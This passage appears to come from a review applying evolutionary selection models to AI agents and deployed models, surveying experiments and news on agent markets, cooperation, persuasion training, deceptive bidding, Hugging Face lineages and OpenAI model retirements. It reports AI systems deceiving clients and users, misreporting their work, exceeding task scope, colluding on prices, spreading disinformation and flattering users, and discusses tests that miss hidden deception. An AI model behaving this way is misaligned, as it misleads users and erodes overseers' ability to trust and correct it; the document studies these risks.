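More accurate agents use more tokens, so the covariance on the right is positive and selection for lower token use also lowers accuracy. With a correlation of 0.82, selection that lowers average token use by one standard deviation lowers average accuracy by 0.82 standard deviations, if the relationship is roughly linear.

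Hintze saw random copying errors slowly damage the facts in a genome when selection did not preserve them. In the token market, selection itself pushed accuracy down, which is a much faster process.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that language models calculate better when they write out their steps. Their experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not estimate how often a less obvious trait will be correlated with one that people reward. They mention one possible example from training, in which models fine-tuned on insecure code became broadly misaligned. The correlation can also depend on the agents' tools. An agent with a calculator could probably give short, accurate answers, so charging for tokens might do little harm. The researchers suggest testing markets that price both traits.

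### What the neutral control adds

The rise in accuracy in the neutral control is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.039), but not after correcting for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.117). The non-significant corrected result is weak evidence against a bias in the rewriting, and a bias would not be surprising. A language model asked to vary a short prompt will often add instructions, and many of these, such as to work carefully, happen to improve arithmetic.

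An earlier calculation with the Price equation probably overestimated how much rewriting contributed to the rise in the first market. It suggested that rewriting might account for about half of the rise, but the control replaced 50 agents per run and the first market replaced only about 18. If every rewrite had the same average effect, 18 would add roughly 11 points, or a fifth of the rise. This estimate is rough because the first few rewrites may matter more than later ones.

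In the token market, selection worked against the bias. Accuracy there fell 27 points from the start and ended 57 points below the control. Agents in the first market used more tokens at the end than those in the control, but the difference was not significant, so Pilgrim and colleagues attribute only the other three of the four changes in accuracy and token use to selection.

The experiments used one model, one kind of task and settings adjusted in a pilot. Other models might rewrite prompts with a different bias or show a weaker link between the two traits.

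### Agents that inherit advice

An earlier study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), gave agents a chance to cooperate, which the arithmetic markets did not. Its agents played the donor game, in which one player decides how much of its money to give away and the recipient gets twice that amount. Twelve agents played twelve rounds, with a different partner each time, and alternated between giving and receiving. The six richest survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations.

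Everyone benefits if everyone gives. Each agent starts with 10 units, so if all donors give everything, the average holding is 15 after the first round and doubles in each of the other eleven, reaching 30,720. But an agent that keeps its money while others give does even better. Agents never meet the same partner twice, so they cannot return a favour directly. However, donors can see how much the recipient gave in its last turn as a donor. They can also see how much the agent that received that gift had given the round before, and so on along a chain of up to three different agents.

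Helping only those with a good reputation can resist simple free riders if

q · b > c

where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with knowledge in place of relatedness. Gifts double in the donor game, so donors have to know the reputation more than half of the time. Cooperation can still collapse if agents that give to everyone become common, because free riders can then exploit them.

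Cooperation increased in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed at most weak improvement, and giving declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. In the three Claude runs where cooperation increased, first-generation agents gave 50 to 54 per cent of their money, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold in initial giving, but five runs are too few to establish one. When donors could also pay to take money away from a recipient, Claude agents became richer on average, while Gemini agents became much poorer because they punished recipients in 14 per cent of encounters.

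These models are now old, so the ranking is of historical interest. Some of the change may also have come from how the models wrote strategies rather than from selection, and the experiment had no neutral control to measure this. The researchers told the agents the rules and the aim, including that the best half would survive, so new agents could improve on the advice they received by reasoning. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, whereas new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

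### Group size and the rules of the game

Later experiments with newer models have also had mixed results on whether cooperation lasts. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games where private and common interests conflict. When agents imitated successful strategies in groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games and everyone became worse off. In groups of four, selection between groups partly preserved cooperation in two of the games.

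One likely reason is that small groups differ more by chance. If half of all agents cooperate and groups form at random, the share of cooperators typically varies by 25 percentage points between groups of four, but by only about 6 points between groups of 64. Selection between groups therefore has much less variation to act on when groups are large.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that models kept a bias towards cooperation in populations of twelve, where successful strategies replaced others one at a time. The paper notes that this seems to conflict with the results for large groups, and leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains the difference.

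The rules of the game can determine whether selection favours cooperation or selfishness. *CoopEval* (2026) gave agents mechanisms that support cooperation, such as contracts, repeated play and reputations. It then calculated how each model's share of the population would change if better-performing models became more common. Under these mechanisms, selection raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to between 90 and 100 per cent, as models that sometimes defected became less common. Selection had spread selfish strategies in large groups, but here it worked against them because cooperating was also the best way to succeed.

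### Training for an audience

Competition can also change models without any agents reproducing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, each model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

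Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content such as false claims. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original models. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, a relative increase of 189 per cent. Llama's share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent, although its posts also became more popular.

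A message's success did not always depend on its harmful content. One version of Qwen's training increased misrepresentation in sales pitches from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, yet the trained model's pitches beat the original model's only 50.1 per cent of the time. The comparison was with models before training, so it cannot show how much of the change would also have followed from fine-tuning on randomly chosen messages, the equivalent of a neutral control.

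The audience selected among messages, and gradient descent then adjusted one set of weights, so no model left more copies than another. The experiment is still relevant to selection among AI models because companies could train competing models this way and customers could then choose the more persuasive one. El and Zou also showed one trained model's pitches to real people, who preferred them to the original model's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

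### Deception in bidding

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrote their own instructions. Two agents bid for a contract, and each knew its own real abilities and weaknesses. A client, played by GPT-4o, saw only their claims. A second GPT-4o agent knew the facts and counted false claims. After a session, the bidding agent reflected on what had happened and revised its instructions to do better.

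Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, this means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once almost everyone uses it. Testing this would require adding a few honest agents to a population of deceivers, or the reverse, and seeing which type spread. Their agents did not reproduce, and each revised its instructions only once.

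Most of the deception was also present before the revision. Even when the instructions did not mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before the revision and in 90 to 98 per cent after it. The share of conversational turns with false claims rose more clearly, for example from 64 to 78 per cent with GPT-5. But GPT-5's success rate rose much more, from 6 to 48 per cent, so improvements in bidding other than deception may explain much of that gain.

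The experiment gives some evidence that honesty transferred less well than deception to new situations. When told to revise its instructions towards deception, Qwen won every contract in nine new scenarios. When told to revise them towards honesty, it won 67 per cent. However, Gemini won every contract in the original setting after revising its instructions towards honesty, though it still made false claims in about 40 per cent of its turns. Deception was useful to these agents, but the results do not show that honest agents would lose out over many generations.

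The four experiments with language models involve different kinds of change:

| Experiment | What changed | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic market | System prompts in a population | Selection among agents, possibly with a bias in rewriting |
| Donor game | Strategies in a population | Selection among agents, and new agents' own reasoning |
| Audience approval | One model's weights | Training on the messages that won |
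| Bidding | One agent's instructions | The agent's revision of itself |

### Harm without selfish agents

The arithmetic market is the clearest evidence that selection can spread a harmful trait that no agent seeks. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks predicts, because the agents cut their costs and gave useless answers. But the customer bore the cost, not the other agents, and this customer paid 100 units for any answer and never went elsewhere. Real customers who can check answers would usually stop paying for useless ones, so the danger is greatest where checking is difficult or too expensive.

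The same process made agents useless in the token market and more accurate in the other market, without their wishing for either result. Hamilton's rule can favour either helping or not helping, and the robots evolved both behaviours, so these experiments do not show a general law in favour of selfishness.

Cooperation between agents can also harm people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents representing different companies could cooperate by fixing prices, and Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Tian (2026) in which agents coordinated their prices after a language model optimised their instructions. An agent that refuses to cooperate in the donor game makes the whole group poorer, but an agent that breaks a price-fixing agreement by lowering its price helps customers.

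## Records of how real models are copied, changed and withdrawn

Pilgrim and colleagues could trace every agent in their markets to one of twenty founders because their program did the copying. Nobody has such a complete record for the models that people use. The largest public record comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and change. Companies that keep their weights private, such as OpenAI, mostly announce only which models they release and retire.

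### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People who upload a model can tag it with the name of its parent and the method they used to change it, such as fine-tuning, quantizing, merging with another model, or training an adapter (a small set of extra weights used with the original ones). The researchers used these tags to build family trees.

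IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants. People made 18 of these directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. Across the site, too, people built on quantized models far less often than on fine-tuned ones, so rounding errors from quantization seldom accumulate over generations.

Most recorded lines of descent are short. About 191,000 models, a tenth of the total, had a recorded parent, meaning a model they were fine-tuned from. Of these, 21 per cent also had a recorded grandparent and 6 per cent a great-grandparent. When the researchers also counted other kinds of descent, some lines reached nearly 40 generations. By comparison, the line that led to EQU in Avida had changed 111 times.

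### Siblings that resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues used each model's tags, such as its licence, task and languages, as a stand-in for DNA. To compare two models, they counted the terms in each set of tags, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated

(v · w) / (|v| |w|)

where v and w are the two lists of weighted counts. The result is 1 if both models have the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no terms in common.

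Models from one family were more alike than random pairs, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than either was like the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If each child changed a random tenth of its parent's traits, it would differ from the parent in 10 per cent of them and from its sibling in about 19 per cent. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if people tend to make the same changes.

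The pattern held for several measures of similarity, but some of it may come from how people fill in the tags. Siblings' tags all include the parent's name, which the parent's own tags lack, and fine-tuning software can add the same text to all its users' tags. Large families also dominate the average. A model with 10,000 fine-tuned children would add almost 50 million sibling pairs, and the whole site had only about 120 million such pairs.

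### Where the traits moved

In 15 per cent of 320,065 recorded cases, a model had a different licence from its parent. Most of these changes went from commercial or restrictive licences to permissive ones, or to "copyleft" ones, which require later versions to stay open. Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences so that 94 per cent of the typical changes between pairs of licences went down the ranking. If the changes were random, a ranking chosen to fit the data would still capture more than half of them, but far fewer than 94 per cent.

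Some uploaders probably broke the original terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the same agreement, but uploaders who changed this licence most often replaced it with one that has no such rule.

Tasks changed in 23 per cent of cases, also mostly in one direction. Fine-tuned models listed fewer languages than their parents, and English increasingly replaced the others. Their documentation was about half as long as their parents', and about 30 per cent of derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated.

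Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends come from "environmental pressures", such as demand for English-language products. That may be right, but a difference between parents and their own offspring belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection would be a difference in how many offspring models have, for example if models with permissive licences had more than models with restrictive ones. One could look for this in the same family trees.

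### Descriptions and downloads

A model's tags don't fully describe its behaviour. Someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text may list only English, although the new model still answers in German. The tags contain even less information about traits such as honesty or flattery, so researchers would have to test the models to measure those.

The records of descent are also incomplete. Laufer and colleagues could include only the relationships that uploaders had recorded, and they counted different sizes of the same company's model as separate families.

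Download counts also don't show how many copies are in use. A test server that fetches a model every night adds 30 downloads a month, but a company can download a model once and run it on a thousand machines. Popularity can also lead to more downloads. Models with a permanent identifier of the kind used for academic papers had 29 times as many downloads as those without. The identifier may have made them look more trustworthy, but people may also have downloaded them because they were already popular.

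### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Developers of private models select among versions before anyone outside can copy them. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model gave up less easily on hard tasks than its predecessor, but it deceived users more often about what it had done and did not reliably stay within the scope of its task.

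This supports Boudry's claim that laboratories select against deception, at least when they detect it. The two changes may also be linked, since a model that keeps trying when a task gets hard may be more inclined to use a tool without permission. Müller and colleagues expect such a trade-off between usefulness and controllability to make breeding AI riskier, although one model is not enough evidence that the two traits are correlated.

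Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the cancelled model's base and apply more reinforcement learning to it for later versions of GPT-6. This is like a dog breeder discarding a litter and breeding from the same parents again. If the deception came from the last stage of training, retraining from the base could remove it. If it came from the base, or if the new training starts from the cancelled model's final weights, later versions will inherit whatever the new training does not remove.

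OpenAI still released other models in the series. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, while the older GPT-6 Astra stayed in service. The shared names do not show how closely these models are related.

### What passes a behavioural test

Retraining a model until it passes its tests can select for honesty, but also for deception that the tests miss. Suppose that of every 100 retrained versions, 20 are honest, 75 deceive in ways that the tests detect, and 5 deceive in ways that they do not. Then 25 versions pass, and 5 of those are deceptive, so testing reduces the deceptive share from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. But if honesty is hard to train, and only 2 versions in 100 are honest while 5 still deceive undetected, then 7 pass and about 71 per cent of those are deceptive.

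Repeating the process ensures that some version eventually passes, but it does not change these proportions. If the developer also trains on the test results, the proportions can get worse, because training may make detectable deception undetectable. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training and using them only for the final decision. Zhang and colleagues caught their cheating coding agent by reading its code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way.

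Selection continues after release. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company withdrew a new version of o4-mini in June 2025, after less than a week, because automatic monitoring had flagged more of its content. Such monitoring covers far more conversations than any test before release.

### Retired models that keep running

OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and from its coding product Codex on 14 October 2026. OpenAI directed users to newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. Developers could still use GPT-5.5 in their own software through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that a version for life sciences research also stayed in service.

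Retirement therefore differs from death in Avida, where an organism that loses its cell is gone. GPT-5.5 lost one large environment and kept a smaller one. OpenAI could also return to the weights at any time, or train a new model on text that GPT-5.5 had written. A retirement notice is not enough to establish whether a lineage has ended, because that depends on what the company builds on next, which the notice does not include.

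OpenAI gives low use as a reason for retiring models, as it did for o3 and GPT-4.5 in May 2026. But users do not choose freely among all models. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 in March, it automatically continued existing conversations on successor models. A count of the successors' users would exaggerate how much people preferred them, because it would include people who had not chosen to switch.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

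GPT-4o is the clearest case of users' attachment keeping a model in service. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and one wrote in a popular Reddit post that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

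The model stayed in ChatGPT for another six months because, according to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company retired it on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure may understate its popularity, because only subscribers had access to the model. If it covers all users, and one in twenty pays, then 2 per cent of subscribers chose GPT-4o. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of messages about the model arrived during a live interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

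Some of GPT-4o's traits outlasted it. OpenAI said that user feedback on GPT-4o had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The developers could give the new models a similar warmth without copying GPT-4o's weights, so a trait that users like can spread from one model to another even if no later model is built from the first one's weights. Nothing in this case suggests that GPT-4o tried to make users attached to it in order to survive.

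Users' preferences had also favoured flattery. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI reversed it within days. The company blamed the problem on having "focused too much on short-term feedback", as MacRumors reported in *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for users of the free and cheapest plans to make it more concise and less flattering. The problem may have persisted because selection against flattery was weak, or because training keeps producing it. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring both the strength of selection and how often training produces flattery.

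### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection with the equation

response = h² · S

The response is the change in the population's average. The selection differential, S, is the average of the chosen parents, weighted by their numbers of offspring, minus the average of the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of a difference between parents that reappears between their offspring. The equation follows from the Price equation if offspring differ from the average in proportion to how much their parents did and reproduction adds no other change.

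Suppose people have made four fine-tuned versions of an open model. A researcher measures flattery by showing each version 100 bad business plans and counting how many it praises. People then fine-tune these versions to make ten new ones.

| Version | Plans praised | New versions made from it | Their average score | The same, if fine-tuning adds 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 41 | 49 |
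| B | 40 | 2 | 47 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 53 | 61 |
| D | 80 | 4 | 59 | 67 |
| Mean | 50 | | 53 | 61 |

The parents' average, weighted by number of offspring, is 60, so S is 10 points. Parents that differ by 20 points have offspring that differ by 6, so heritability is 0.3. The equation predicts a response of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, and the new versions do average 53.

In the last column, everyone fine-tunes on popular examples that contain a lot of praise, which adds 8 points to every new version. The average rises by 11 points, but selection still accounts for only 3 of those points. If people had chosen parents at random, the average would have risen to 58. The column could also reproduce the pattern from Hugging Face. For example, two of D's offspring might score 66 and 68, only 2 points from each other but at least 12 from their parent.

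Heritability is much higher when nobody changes the model. If users switch from A to D, they get exact copies of D, so h² is 1 and the flattery the average user receives rises by the full selection differential. Selection among finished models can therefore change what users experience faster than selection among the parents of new models.

### Data for a real measurement

A study of flattery in real models would need four kinds of data.

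| Data | Models on Hugging Face | Private models |
|---|---|---|
| Who descends from whom | Tags, if the uploader added them | Known to the developer |
| Flattery scores of parents and offspring | Anyone can test the published weights | Outsiders can test models that are still available |
| Copies in use over time | Downloads only | The developer's records, with an occasional public figure |
| What random survival would produce | Researchers can calculate it from the rest | The same, if the developer shares the rest |

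For the last of these, a researcher can shuffle the numbers of offspring among the versions and recalculate S each time. In the example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four versions in 24 ways, and only the observed one gives an S as high as 10, so random assignment would produce it about 4 per cent of the time. Shuffling serves the same purpose as a neutral control, but it uses existing records, so it cannot show what the people who fine-tuned the models would have done with different parents.

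Measurement error would make flattery look less heritable than it is. A score based on 100 plans typically has an error of about 5 points. That error hardly matters when versions' scores range from 20 to 80. But if their true scores typically differed from the average by only 5 points, half of the variation in the parents' measured scores would be noise, and the estimated heritability would be about half its real value.

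Heritability can also look too high. If the same company makes both a parent and its offspring, they may resemble each other because the company used similar training examples. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning parents with different scores on identical examples and measuring how much of the difference in scores remained.

A large S would still not prove that people chose models for their flattery. D might have more offspring because it is also better at writing code. Accuracy similarly fell in the token market although nobody had selected against it. Comparing versions of similar size and ability would help. OpenAI also keeps some retired models available through its API, so researchers can give the old and new models the same test on the same day.

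### Lineage records and release thresholds

Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep much of the missing data. The records would cover the descent of prompts, memories and merged models, as well as tools, adapters, deployment settings and reward models, which score answers during training. Records of reward models would be especially useful here because researchers could use them to see whether training itself had pushed every new version towards flattery.

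They also want companies to meet fixed conditions before releasing an agent. The agent must not be able to acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. It must run in an isolated environment, with an independent log of risky actions, and pass shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance. Each variant would carry a digital signature, and if the developer revoked it, computers that check signatures would refuse to run that variant. Revocation could stop a variant from spreading through companies that cooperate, but not through people who run published weights on their own machines.

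One can apply their five properties to the "dots" that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, which are agents that work continuously, each with its own cloud computer. A dot has access to the outside world and a memory that changes over time, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to favour versions that customers use. But a user has to create each dot, so it does not replicate by itself. Its memory would count as inheritance only if a new dot started with it. A feature that copied a successful dot along with its memory would add heredity, so an assessment would have to be repeated whenever a product changed.

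Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness as an example of why such assessments are urgent, but it is a less clear case. This agent rewrites its prompt, skills and memory while it runs, and can also update its model. As long as nobody copies the changed agent, this is closer to learning than to evolution.

Experience with Hugging Face suggests that voluntary records will have gaps. Researchers may be able to fill some of them by examining the models themselves. The newsletter manlius describes proposals by Horwitz and colleagues to reconstruct where a model came from and how people changed it. Reconstruction is more promising for weights than for text, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of a parent's weights nearly unchanged, whereas a prompt can lose its original wording after a few rewrites, as the messages in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains did. Developers would have to record the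 parent of a prompt or memory when it is copied.
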